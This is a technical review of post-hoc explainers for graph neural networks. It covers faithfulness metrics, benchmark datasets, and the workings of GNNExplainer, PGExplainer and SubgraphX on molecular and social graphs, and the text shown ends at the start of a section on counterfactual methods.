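# Benchmarking post-hoc explainers for graph neural networks on molecular and social graphs

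## Graph neural networks, explanations and the measures of faithfulness

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds, while in a social graph, the nodes are people and an edge joins any two who have interacted. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a vector for each node by repeatedly updating the vector with messages from the node's neighbours. After training on labelled examples, a GNN can predict whether a compound causes mutations in bacteria, or what kind of forum an online discussion came from.

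A GNN's predictions come without explanations. A post-hoc explainer is a method that researchers apply to a trained GNN to find the parts of the input that supposedly drove a single prediction. For a molecule, these are usually a few bonds. Two well-known explainers are GNNExplainer and SubgraphX. The most important property of an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which it identifies what the model used. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly in a network with thousands of parameters, so they test it by deleting the highlighted bonds, or everything else, and recording how the prediction changes.

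### Message passing

The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes the computation that nearly all GNNs share. Each node $v$ starts with a feature vector $h_v$, which for an atom might encode the chemical element. In every round, each neighbour $u$ sends $v$ a message computed from the vectors of both nodes and, in some models, from the features of the edge between them. Node $v$ combines the incoming messages with a function that ignores their order, such as a sum, mean or maximum, and uses the result to update its own vector. After $k$ rounds, a node's vector depends only on the part of the graph within $k$ steps of it, which for an atom in a three-layer network means within three bonds.

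In node classification, the network predicts a label for each node from that node's final vector, for example whether an account is fraudulent. In graph classification, it pools the vectors of all nodes into one, a step called the readout, and predicts a single label for the whole graph, for example whether a molecule is mutagenic. Most of the work on molecules concerns graph classification.

Architectures differ mainly in how they combine messages, and four recur in studies of explainers. Below, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function.

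- The graph convolutional network (GCN) weights each message by the degrees of the two nodes, where the degree $d$ is the number of edges at a node, plus one for the node itself: $h_v' = \sigma\big(W \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} h_u / \sqrt{d_u d_v}\big)$.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the messages up with equal weight and passes the total through a small ordinary neural network, or MLP: $h_v' = \mathrm{MLP}\big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u\big)$, where $\epsilon$ is a learned or fixed number.
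- The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much each neighbour should count: $h_v' = \sigma\big(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \alpha_{uv} W h_u\big)$. It computes the weights $\alpha_{uv}$ from the features of both nodes and scales them to sum to one over the neighbourhood.
- GraphSAGE draws a random sample of neighbours, aggregates their vectors by a mean, a maximum or another pooling function, and sets the result beside the node's own vector instead of adding the two: $h_v' = \sigma\big(W\,[\,h_v \,\|\, \mathrm{AGG}(\{h_u\})\,]\big)$.

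These choices determine what information a model can use. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) give a simple example in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, which introduced GIN. If one node has two identical neighbours and another has three of the same kind, a sum gives different totals for the two nodes, while a mean or a maximum gives the same value for both. They observed this effect on REDDIT-B, a two-class set of online discussions, after giving every node the same feature vector so that the graphs differed only in structure. GIN classified 92.4% of the graphs correctly, while the networks that used means got 50.0%, which is chance. If an explanation of one of those mean-based models cited the number of replies a user received, it would be false, however sensible it sounded.

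The effect of removing an edge also depends on the architecture. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish structural deletion, which removes the edge from the graph and recomputes everything, from message suppression, which keeps the edge but blocks its message. In a GCN, structural deletion lowers the degrees of the edge's two nodes, which raises the weights of their remaining messages. It also raises the remaining attention weights in GATv2, a revised GAT. GIN gives every message a weight of one, so the two operations produce identical results.

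### What an explainer returns

Most explainers return a score for each edge. GNNExplainer, for example, learns a soft mask, which assigns every edge in the graph a number between 0 and 1. A long list of scores is hard to read and test, so researchers select a subset of edges, either those above a threshold or the $k$ with the highest scores. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023), a large independent benchmark, uses the top $k$. These edges need not be connected, so the top three bonds in a molecule may be far apart.

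SubgraphX searches for a connected set of nodes and returns it with all the edges among those nodes. This output has no edge scores to rank, so it must be converted before it can be compared with GNNExplainer's. Kosan and colleagues took the 20 best subgraphs that SubgraphX found for each graph, gave every edge one point for each subgraph that contained it, and normalised the totals. This method is reasonable, but it is not part of SubgraphX, and another conversion could produce a different ranking.

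A smaller problem is that "top $k$ edges" is ambiguous. Message passing treats an undirected bond between atoms $u$ and $v$ as two arcs, one in each direction, and an explainer may score them separately. Removing ten arcs can therefore delete five whole bonds or block ten bonds in one direction only. Di Mauro and colleagues ran their tests with both arcs and bonds as the unit and report that the choice can change the conclusion.

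For node classification, the output has the same form but covers only the nodes and edges close enough to the classified node to affect its prediction.

### Faithful or plausible, factual or counterfactual

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation matches the reason given by a human expert or an annotation. It is easy to confuse with faithfulness, because an explanation that highlights the expected chemical group looks correct even if the model has learned something else. Suppose a GNN classifies compounds as mutagenic because of their carbon rings, and an explainer highlights a nitro group, which chemists associate with mutations. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that highlighted the rings would be faithful, though a chemist might well find it less plausible.

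Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, an early survey that set much of the field's vocabulary, insist that explanations should identify features "important for the model, not our humans". Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, criticize benchmarks that score explainers on planted patterns for the same reason, since a trained model may have learned other patterns. This matters even where the chemistry is settled. In the benchmark of Kosan and colleagues, a GCN misclassified about 13% of the compounds in the Mutagenicity dataset, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction has to show what led the model to the error. Some studies avoid the problem by testing only on correctly classified graphs, as *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) does.

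Explanations can also be divided into factual and counterfactual ones. A factual explanation is a small part of the graph that is enough by itself to yield the original prediction. Kosan and colleagues define the ideal as the subgraph with the fewest edges among all those that the model assigns to the same class as the whole graph. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the graph that makes the model predict another class. The ideal is the smallest such change, usually measured by the number of edges edited. For a compound classified as mutagenic, a factual explanation might be three bonds that suffice for that prediction, and a counterfactual explanation might be the one bond whose removal changes the prediction to "non-mutagenic". Practical explainers only approximate these ideals.

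If deleting a factual explanation from the graph changes the predicted class, the remaining graph is a counterfactual, though a smaller change would usually have been enough.

### The measures

Let $G_i$ be the $i$-th of $N$ graphs, $S_i$ its explanation, and $G_i \setminus S_i$ what remains after deleting the explanation. Let $\hat{y}(\cdot)$ be the class the model predicts, and $p(\cdot)$ the probability it gives to the class it predicted for the whole graph. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

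Two measures count classes. Sufficiency is the share of graphs whose predicted class is unchanged when only the explanation is kept, and necessity is the share whose predicted class changes when the explanation is removed:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(S_i) = \hat{y}(G_i)], \qquad \text{Necessity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(G_i \setminus S_i) \neq \hat{y}(G_i)].$$

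Two more carry out the same deletions but record how far the model's score falls:

$$\text{Fidelity}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(p(G_i) - p(G_i \setminus S_i)\big), \qquad \text{Fidelity}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(p(G_i) - p(S_i)\big).$$

A good explanation has a high Fidelity+, because removing it lowers the prediction score, and a low Fidelity-, because keeping only the explanation preserves the score. Both measures can be negative. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) interprets a negative Fidelity+ as a sign that the explainer missed the important nodes, because removing the nodes it chose strengthened the prediction. A negative Fidelity- is less concerning, since it means the discarded part of the graph was evidence against the prediction.

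Yuan and colleagues also define a version of each Fidelity score that uses accuracy instead of probability. It compares how often the model gives the reference label $y_i$ before and after the deletion. In their text, $y_i$ is the model's own original prediction, so the model always matches it before the deletion. The accuracy version of Fidelity+ then equals necessity, and the accuracy version of Fidelity- equals one minus sufficiency. These equalities no longer hold if a study takes $y_i$ to be the true label, because a deletion that corrects a wrong prediction lowers the score even though the predicted class changed. Interpreting a reported "Fidelity+ (accuracy)" therefore requires knowing which label the study used.

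Sparsity measures how small the explanation is. With $|\cdot|$ for the number of edges,

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big(1 - \frac{|S_i|}{|G_i|}\Big),$$

so a high value means a small explanation. The Fidelity scores mean little without it. An explanation that contains the whole graph has a perfect Fidelity- of zero and tells nobody anything. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing explainers only at equal sparsity, for instance by making each of them select the same percentage of the edges. Others avoid a single cut. Di Mauro and colleagues remove the top 10% of arcs, then the top 20%, and so on up to half, and take the area under the resulting curve.

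For counterfactual explainers the natural measure is the flip rate, the share of graphs for which the explainer's edit changes the predicted class. If $G_i^{*}$ is the edited graph,

$$\text{Flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(G_i^{*}) \neq \hat{y}(G_i)].$$

Stability, finally, concerns whether an explainer gives the same answer after a new random seed, added noise or a change of model. The usual yardstick is the Jaccard index of the two sets of edges $A$ and $B$,

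$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which runs from 0 for no edge in common to 1 for identical sets. It falls faster than intuition suggests. Two explanations of ten edges that agree on five of them share 5 edges out of 15 and score 0.33.

None of these measures has a fixed value that counts as good. Yuan and colleagues found that random explanations covering 30% of the graph scored a Fidelity+ of 0.12 on BBBP, a set of molecules, and 0.49 on BA-2Motifs, an artificial dataset in which the class depends on which of two small patterns the graph contains. A Fidelity+ of 0.45 would therefore be well above chance on BBBP but below chance on BA-2Motifs. Deletion also produces out-of-distribution graphs, such as three bonds cut out of a molecule, and the model's score may fall partly because these graphs are unlike its training data. For this reason, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution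 Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* uses Fidelity only to compare methods under a shared protocol.

### A worked example

Take a molecule with 8 bonds that a model classifies as mutagenic with probability 0.90. There are two classes, so the verdict changes when the probability drops below 0.50. Explainer A selects 3 bonds. With only those bonds in place the probability is 0.80, and with those bonds deleted it is 0.40. Then

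- Fidelity- is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10,
- Fidelity+ is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50,
- sparsity is 1 − 3/8 = 0.625.

The class survives when the explanation stands alone and changes when it goes, so this molecule counts towards both sufficiency and necessity.

Explainer B selects 3 other bonds. The model outputs 0.55 when given only those bonds and 0.85 when given the rest of the molecule without them. It predicts "mutagenic" in both cases, so B's explanation is sufficient but not necessary, presumably because other bonds carry the same information. Fidelity- is 0.35 and Fidelity+ is 0.05.

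A and B get the same sufficiency score here because the measure checks only whether the probability is above 0.50, and both 0.80 and 0.55 are. A benchmark that reported only sufficiency would give these explainers the same score on this molecule, although deletion shows that A found something the model depends on. Checking only the predicted class can also give an explanation too little credit. An explanation whose removal cut the probability from 0.90 to 0.51 would score zero for necessity because the class would not change.

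Some papers combine the two Fidelity scores into one. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) reports Fidelity+ minus Fidelity-, averaged over several levels of sparsity. At this sparsity, the difference is 0.40 for A and −0.30 for B, which ranks them sensibly. But an explanation that gave 0.90 when kept and 0.50 when removed would also score 0.40, even though it preserves the prediction perfectly and is less necessary than A's.

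### The same word for different quantities

The definitions above are common but far from universal, and two of the terms, including "sufficiency", are easily misread. Kosan and colleagues use "sufficiency" for a share of graphs, and a high value is good for a factual explanation. *PROVEX* (2025), a system that explains alerts from network-intrusion software, uses it for the fall in probability when only the explanation is kept. This is Fidelity-, for which low is good, so the system's reported sufficiency of 0.15 is a good result, though it would be a very poor one on Kosan and colleagues' scale. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) write in the metrics review of *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* that fidelity+ is "also called sufficiency", although Di Mauro and colleagues and most others pair Fidelity+ with necessity. Explainer A's result in the worked example could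 therefore be reported as a sufficiency of 1, 0.10 or 0.50.

This makes even surveys of the field hard to interpret. Proszewska and Siddharth's table of what 19 earlier papers measured lists 16 as measuring sufficiency and only 7 as measuring necessity. Given their remark about fidelity+, it is uncertain which deletion some of those 16 papers used.

The other is "sparsity", which Yuan and colleagues describe in words as the fraction of features that the explainer selects, but define in a formula as the fraction it leaves out. The formula has prevailed, but *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* uses the word for the size of the explanation relative to the graph, so A's 0.625 would become 0.375. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) uses "soft sparsity" for the average of the edge scores before any cut. The value also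 depends on whether nodes or edges are counted, and SubgraphX counts nodes. If the 8-bond molecule has no rings, it has 9 atoms, three joined bonds touch 4 of them, and the sparsity of the same explanation is 0.56. Proszewska and Siddharth leave sparsity out of their framework because, they argue, it rewards brevity over faithfulness and may favour explanations that omit something critical.

Kosan and colleagues score counterfactual explainers by applying the sufficiency formula to the edited graph, which gives the share of graphs whose predicted class did not change. In their 2024 conference slides, they label the formula "Higher is better" for factual explainers and "Lower is better" for counterfactual ones. Counterfactual sufficiency is one minus the flip rate, so a value of 0.90 means that the explainer found an edit that changed the predicted class for one graph in ten.

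"Stability" also has more than one meaning. Nerini and colleagues run an explainer twice on the same input, scale each vector of edge scores to unit length, and subtract half the distance between the two vectors from 1. Two runs with positive scores and no edges in common still get 0.29, whereas their Jaccard index would be 0. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* uses "stability" to mean how little Fidelity varies as the explanation grows or shrinks.

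### The datasets

Eight graph-classification datasets account for a large part of the published comparisons. The averages below are the totals listed by Kosan and colleagues divided by the number of graphs. For ogbg-molhiv, this gives an average of 55 edges and 25.5 atoms per molecule, about twice as many edges as the other molecular datasets would suggest. Their total seems to count every bond twice, so the table uses half that number of edges.

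| Dataset | Graphs | Average nodes | Average edges | What the label records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 17.9 | 19.8 | Whether a compound is mutagenic to a bacterium |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 30.3 | 30.8 | Whether a compound is mutagenic to a bacterium |
| AIDS | 2,000 | 15.7 | 16.2 | Whether a molecule is active against HIV |
| NCI1 | 4,110 | 29.9 | 32.3 | Result of an anti-cancer screen on lung cancer cells |
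| ogbg-molhiv | 41,127 | 25.5 | 27.5 | Whether a molecule inhibits replication of HIV |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 39.1 | 72.8 | Whether a protein is an enzyme |
| IMDB-B | 1,000 | 19.8 | 96.5 | Genre of an actor's film network: action or romance |
| REDDIT-B | 2,000 | 429.6 | 497.8 | Type of forum: question-and-answer or discussion |

In PROTEINS, the nodes are amino acids, and an edge joins any two less than 6 angstroms apart. Each IMDB-B graph centres on one actor and links people who appeared in the same film. In REDDIT-B, the nodes are users, and an edge joins two users if one replied to the other.

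MUTAG and Mutagenicity are easy to mix up, but they differ by a factor of 23 in the number of graphs. Kosan and colleagues hold back a tenth of each dataset for testing. For MUTAG that is about 19 molecules, so one molecule changes the flip rate by about 5 percentage points. Nodes in the social datasets have no features of their own, so each study must invent some. Xu and colleagues gave all REDDIT-B nodes the same vector, while the version in GNNX-BENCH has 3,063 features per node. Models trained on these two versions receive different information, so a faithful explanation of one model may not resemble a faithful explanation of the other.

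Graph size matters more than any of this for interpreting the results. The average graph has about 31 edges in Mutagenicity, 97 in IMDB-B and 498 in REDDIT-B. An explanation of 10 edges, which Kosan and colleagues use in several tests, therefore has a sparsity of 0.68 on an average Mutagenicity graph, 0.90 on IMDB-B and 0.98 on REDDIT-B. On AIDS, it includes 10 of the average molecule's 16 bonds, which makes the prediction easy to preserve.

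The same arithmetic inflates stability on small graphs. Two sets of 10 edges picked at random from a 16-edge AIDS molecule would share about six edges, giving a Jaccard index of roughly 0.45. Random picks would give about 0.19 on an average Mutagenicity graph and about 0.05 on an average IMDB-B graph. An index of 0.5 is therefore barely above chance on AIDS but shows substantial agreement on IMDB-B.

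Exhaustive search also becomes infeasible on larger graphs. A molecule with 31 bonds has about 44 million subsets of 10 bonds, and each would need its own run of the model. A discussion with 498 edges has about 2 × 10²⁰ subsets of 10 edges.

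## How GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and the other explainers work

An average Mutagenicity molecule has 44 million possible sets of 10 bonds, too many to test, so every explainer needs a faster way to find a good set. GNNExplainer gives each bond a weight and tunes the weights by gradient descent. PGExplainer trains a small network that predicts the weights for any graph. SubgraphX searches connected subgraphs but examines only a tiny sample of them. Most counterfactual methods adapt the approaches of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer to change the prediction rather than preserve it, but CLEAR generates a whole new graph.

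Explainers can also be transductive or inductive. A transductive explainer starts from scratch on each graph. Researchers train an inductive explainer once, on many graphs, and can then apply it to new ones.

### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for the small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the model's prediction $Y$:

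$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\, X=X_S).$$

$H$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. The first term depends only on the trained model, which is fixed, so maximising the mutual information means minimising the second term. The best subgraph is therefore the one on which the model is most certain.

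A fragment can have very low entropy and still be a terrible explanation. For example, a model might classify a whole molecule as mutagenic but be 99% sure that the fragment is non-mutagenic. The version that Ying and colleagues run avoids this problem by minimising $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the originally predicted class. In the 8-bond molecule example, explainer A's bonds preserved a probability of 0.80 and explainer B's a probability of 0.55, so their losses are 0.22 and 0.60.

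GNNExplainer's loss falls as Fidelity- falls, because both depend on the model's score when only the explanation is kept. The loss does not depend on what the model predicts when the explanation is removed. GNNExplainer is therefore a factual explainer. Its explanations may also be necessary for the prediction, but it does not optimize for that.

GNNExplainer uses a soft mask over the edges because gradient descent can't directly optimize a discrete choice of which edges to keep. It assigns each edge $e$ a real number $M_e$ and applies the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to get a weight $m_e$ between 0 and 1. The model then runs on the full graph with each edge scaled by its weight, so an edge with a weight of 0 carries no message and one with a weight of 0.3 carries a weakened message.

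Ying and colleagues interpret $m_e$ as the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation, independently of the other edges. Strictly, this would require averaging the loss over many randomly drawn subgraphs. GNNExplainer instead runs the model once on the average graph. Jensen's inequality would justify this shortcut if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the shortcut because it often led to good explanations in practice.

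**The penalties.** If the loss contained only $-\log p$, a mask of all ones would reproduce the original prediction and explain nothing. Two further terms prevent this:

$$\mathcal{L}(M) = -\log p \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_e m_e \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_e \big[-m_e \log m_e - (1-m_e)\log(1-m_e)\big].$$

The first penalty grows with the size of the explanation. Its coefficient in the paper is 0.005, so, ignoring the other penalty, dropping an edge reduces the loss only if it lowers $p$ by less than about half a percent of its value. The second penalty is the entropy of each weight. It equals 0.69 for a weight of 0.5, 0.33 for 0.9 and zero for 0 or 1, so it pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

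**The feature mask.** GNNExplainer can learn a second mask at the same time, with one entry for each feature and shared by all nodes. For molecules, this mask selects chemical elements. Simply setting the hidden features to zero would miss some important ones. A carbon atom already has a zero in its "nitrogen" entry, for example, so hiding that entry changes nothing, even if the model relies on the atom not being nitrogen. GNNExplainer therefore fills the hidden entries with values drawn at random from the data:

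$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F,$$

where $Z$ holds the random values, $F$ is the feature mask and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

For each graph, GNNExplainer starts a new mask and adjusts it for 100 to 300 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so 300 steps can shift $M_e$ by roughly 0.3. An edge that starts with a weight of 0.50 would end at 0.57 at most. With these settings, the mask yields a ranking of the edges, but few weights can come near 0 or 1.

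Finally, GNNExplainer removes edges that score below a threshold. It uses the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least a chosen size, which Ying and colleagues set to 10 for real datasets, and keeps all edges tied at the threshold. For graph classification, it then keeps only the largest connected piece. Kosan and colleagues omit this last step when they take the top $k$ edges, so two studies that report results for GNNExplainer can be testing different outputs.

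### What the cut loses

GNNExplainer's optimiser evaluates a weighted version of the whole graph, in which every edge carries a weakened message. The subgraph that GNNExplainer returns drops the rejected edges and restores the selected ones to full strength. The optimiser never evaluates this subgraph, so the model's prediction for it may differ from the prediction for the weighted graph.

Suppose, for example, that a GIN, which adds messages up, predicts "mutagenic" when the messages reaching a certain atom total at least 1.5, and three bonds each send a message of 1. A mask with a weight of 0.6 on each bond gives a total of 1.8, so the prediction stays the same. If the cut leaves only one of the three bonds, the total is 1 and the prediction changes. The size penalty does little to help, because it is the same for three weights of 0.5 as for weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The entropy penalty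 is lower for the second mask, but that mask still gives one bond a weight of 0.5, which neither fully keeps nor fully removes it.

The fractional weights also cause a separate problem before the cut. No molecule in the training data has a bond at 37% strength, so the model's response to such a bond may reveal little about how it treats real molecules. In *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022) criticise soft masks for introducing evidence, meaning that the pattern of weights can add information that was not in the original graph.

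The cut also discards the sizes of the weights. The weights of the tenth and eleventh edges may differ by 0.001, yet only the tenth edge becomes part of the explanation. Keeping only the largest connected piece can lose even more. If a molecule has a nitro group at each end and the model uses both, that step removes one of them, however high its weights.

### PGExplainer

GNNExplainer fits a separate mask for each graph, so nothing it learns from one molecule carries over to the next. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduces PGExplainer, which replaces the separate masks with one small network, trained on many graphs, that scores every edge. PGExplainer is therefore inductive, and it scores a new graph in a single pass over its edges.

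The scoring network takes the vectors that the GNN has computed for the two ends of an edge, $z_i$ and $z_j$, and returns a number:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j]).$$

In node classification, the network also receives the vector of the node whose label is being explained, since an edge may matter for one node's label but not another's. It has one hidden layer of 64 units, and its size does not depend on the size of the graph.

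During training, PGExplainer treats the edges as independent random choices, where a higher $\omega_{ij}$ makes edge $(i,j)$ more likely to be selected. It draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each edge and computes the weight

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right).$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to 0 or 1. The GNN runs on the weighted graph, and the scoring network learns to bring the output close to the original prediction, with size and entropy penalties like those of GNNExplainer. The objective is again factual. After training, PGExplainer stops sampling, ranks the edges by $\omega_{ij}$ and returns the top ones.

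PGExplainer's weights are nearly discrete only at a low temperature, which limits Tan and colleagues' claim that they remedy the problems of soft masks. Luo and colleagues lower $\tau$ only from 5 to 2, because they found that relatively high temperatures worked well. An edge with $\omega_{ij} = 2$, which corresponds to a selection probability of 0.88, has a median weight of 0.60 at the start of training and 0.73 at the end. The GNN therefore still receives a soft mask for most edges, and the final selection leaves the same gap between the graph that was optimised and the subgraph that PGExplainer returns.

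Sharing one network also limits PGExplainer's scores. Two nitro groups with the same surroundings within the GNN's reach get identical scores, which helps if the GNN uses both. But if either group alone would be enough for the prediction and the two are far apart, PGExplainer cannot mark one as redundant.

PGExplainer's selected edges need not be connected. Luo and colleagues propose an optional penalty that favours edges with a common node, but they left it out of their main experiments. Kosan and colleagues nonetheless list connectivity among PGExplainer's constraints. PGExplainer has no feature mask.

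Two other factual explainers are also inductive. GEM first uses Granger causality to estimate how much each part of a graph contributes to the prediction. It then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, to explain new graphs. TAGExplainer first trains an explainer for the GNN's internal vectors without using any particular prediction task, then connects it to a specific task.

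### SubgraphX: searching by pruning

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, argue that scoring edges separately ignores how they work together, and that the top-scoring edges may not be connected. SubgraphX therefore scores whole connected subgraphs. It finds candidates with Monte Carlo tree search and scores each one with a Shapley value from game theory.

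SubgraphX's search tree starts from the whole graph, and each branch removes one node and its edges. If a removal breaks the graph apart, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece, so every candidate is connected. A path ends when the subgraph is down to a chosen number of nodes.

Each step offers many possible removals, so SubgraphX considers only 12. For molecules, Yuan and colleagues choose the 12 atoms with the fewest bonds, so the search tends to trim a molecule from its outer ends. They also tried removing the best-connected nodes first, which was five times faster but gave less faithful explanations.

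One iteration of the search follows a single path from the whole graph to a small subgraph. At each step, SubgraphX takes the branch $b$ with the highest value of

$$Q(b) + \lambda\, R(b)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{b'} C(b')}}{1 + C(b)}.$$

$R(b)$ is the score of the subgraph that the branch leads to directly. $C(b)$ is the number of times earlier iterations took the branch, and $Q(b)$ is the average score of the final subgraphs those iterations reached. The sum runs over all branches available at that point. The second term favors branches with a high $R(b)$ and few visits, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

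Suppose two branches have $R$ values of 0.30 and 0.20, and the first iteration took the first branch and ended at a subgraph with a score of 0.35. With $\lambda = 10$, which Yuan and colleagues use for most models, the first branch now has a value of 0.35 + 10 × 0.30 × 1/2 = 1.85, and the second has 0 + 10 × 0.20 × 1/1 = 2.00. The second iteration therefore tries the second branch, although its immediate score is lower. If that path ends with a score of 0.25, the values become 2.47 and 1.66, and the third iteration returns to the first branch.

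At the end of each path, SubgraphX adds 1 to the count of every branch on it and updates the averages with the final subgraph's score. In principle, later iterations concentrate on branches that have led to good results. But the published experiments used only 20 iterations, and with $\lambda = 10$ the bonus at the first step never drops below about 2.2 times $R(b)$, even for a branch that every earlier iteration took. The search therefore depends more on immediate scores and visit counts than on the averages, unless the final subgraphs score much better than the branch's own subgraph.

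SubgraphX returns the highest-scoring subgraph among those at the ends of the paths, so 20 iterations produce at most 20 candidates. It can also return a larger subgraph from the middle of a path if a study needs explanations of a particular size.

### The Shapley value of a subgraph

Yuan and colleagues score a candidate subgraph $S$ by its Shapley value, which reflects how $S$ interacts with the rest of the graph. The Shapley value was designed to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among its players. Here, $S$ as a whole is one player, each node outside $S$ is a separate player, and the winnings are the probability of the predicted class. Yuan and colleagues also test a simpler baseline, which scores $S$ by running the model on it alone.

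For any coalition $T$ of the other players, the contribution of $S$ is the change in probability when $S$ joins, $f(T \cup \{S\}) - f(T)$. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these contributions over all coalitions. With $n$ players in total,

$$\phi(S) = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(T \cup \{S\}) - f(T)\big].$$

If the players join in a random order, the weight of $T$ is the probability that exactly the members of $T$ join before $S$.

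Consider a subgraph $S$ and two other atoms, $a$ and $b$. The model gives these probabilities when only the listed players are present:

| Players present | Probability |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| $S$ | 0.6 |
| $a$ | 0.2 |
| $b$ | 0.1 |
| $S$ and $a$ | 0.8 |
| $S$ and $b$ | 0.6 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.5 |
| $S$, $a$ and $b$ | 0.9 |

There are four coalitions that $S$ can join:

| Coalition before $S$ joins | Contribution of $S$ | Weight |
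|---|---|---|
| none | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 1/3 |
| $a$ | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 1/6 |
| $b$ | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 1/6 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is 0.167 + 0.100 + 0.083 + 0.133 = 0.483. The same calculation gives 0.233 for $a$ and 0.083 for $b$. The three values sum to 0.8, the difference between the probability with everyone present and the probability with nobody present.

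Fidelity+ removes $S$ from the complete graph, so it uses only the last row of this table and would give $S$ a score of 0.4. Running the model on $S$ alone corresponds to the first row. The Shapley value includes both rows and the cases in between. For example, $a$ alone adds 0.1 and $b$ alone adds nothing, but together they add 0.4, so part of their contribution comes from their combination.

Yuan and colleagues point out that the Shapley value is the only score that satisfies four axioms of fair division, including that the shares add up to the total. But the axioms apply within a single game, and SubgraphX compares candidate subgraphs using values from games with different players. The axioms therefore do not imply that the subgraph with the higher value is the better explanation.

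### Shortcuts in SubgraphX

The number of coalitions doubles with every additional player, so SubgraphX approximates the value, partly by including only players within $L$ steps of the subgraph. Here $L$ is the number of layers in the GNN, and message passing cannot carry information any further. In graph classification, this restriction is still an approximation, because the readout pools the vectors of all nodes and the layers after it can combine distant parts of the graph.

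Second, SubgraphX samples 100 coalitions and averages the contributions of $S$. For this average to approach the Shapley value, the sampling must follow the weights in the formula, for example by shuffling the players and taking those that come before $S$. In the example above, if every coalition were equally likely, the average would approach 0.5 instead of 0.483. With correct sampling, 100 draws would give a standard error of about 0.007, which is small enough to separate candidates unless their scores are very close. Each draw takes two runs of the model, so scoring 12 possible removals takes 2,400 runs. This is the main reason SubgraphX is slow.

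The model also needs some input for absent players. SubgraphX leaves their nodes and edges in the graph and sets their features to zero because, Yuan and colleagues argue, graphs are very sensitive to structural changes. This differs from both structural deletion and message suppression. A zeroed atom contributes no features in the first round of message passing, but it receives information from its neighbours and passes it on in the next round. It still counts towards its neighbours' degrees, which a GCN uses to weight messages.

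Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, criticise this choice and instead block the messages on the explanation's edges, which lowers SubgraphX's fidelity considerably. Part of that drop may occur because SubgraphX looks for subgraphs that matter when features are zeroed, and these may differ from the ones that matter when edges are blocked. Zeroing is also not a neutral way to remove an atom, since a vector of zeros matches no chemical element and probably never appeared in the model's training data.

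### Methods that look for a counterfactual

Tan and colleagues show how much factual and counterfactual explanations can differ, using a compound that the model classifies as mutagenic because of a nitro group on a carbon ring. The factual explanation contains the whole group and some unneeded edges from other rings. The counterfactual explanation contains only three edges, because removing them is enough to break up the group, so it leaves out some of what led the model to classify the compound as mutagenic.

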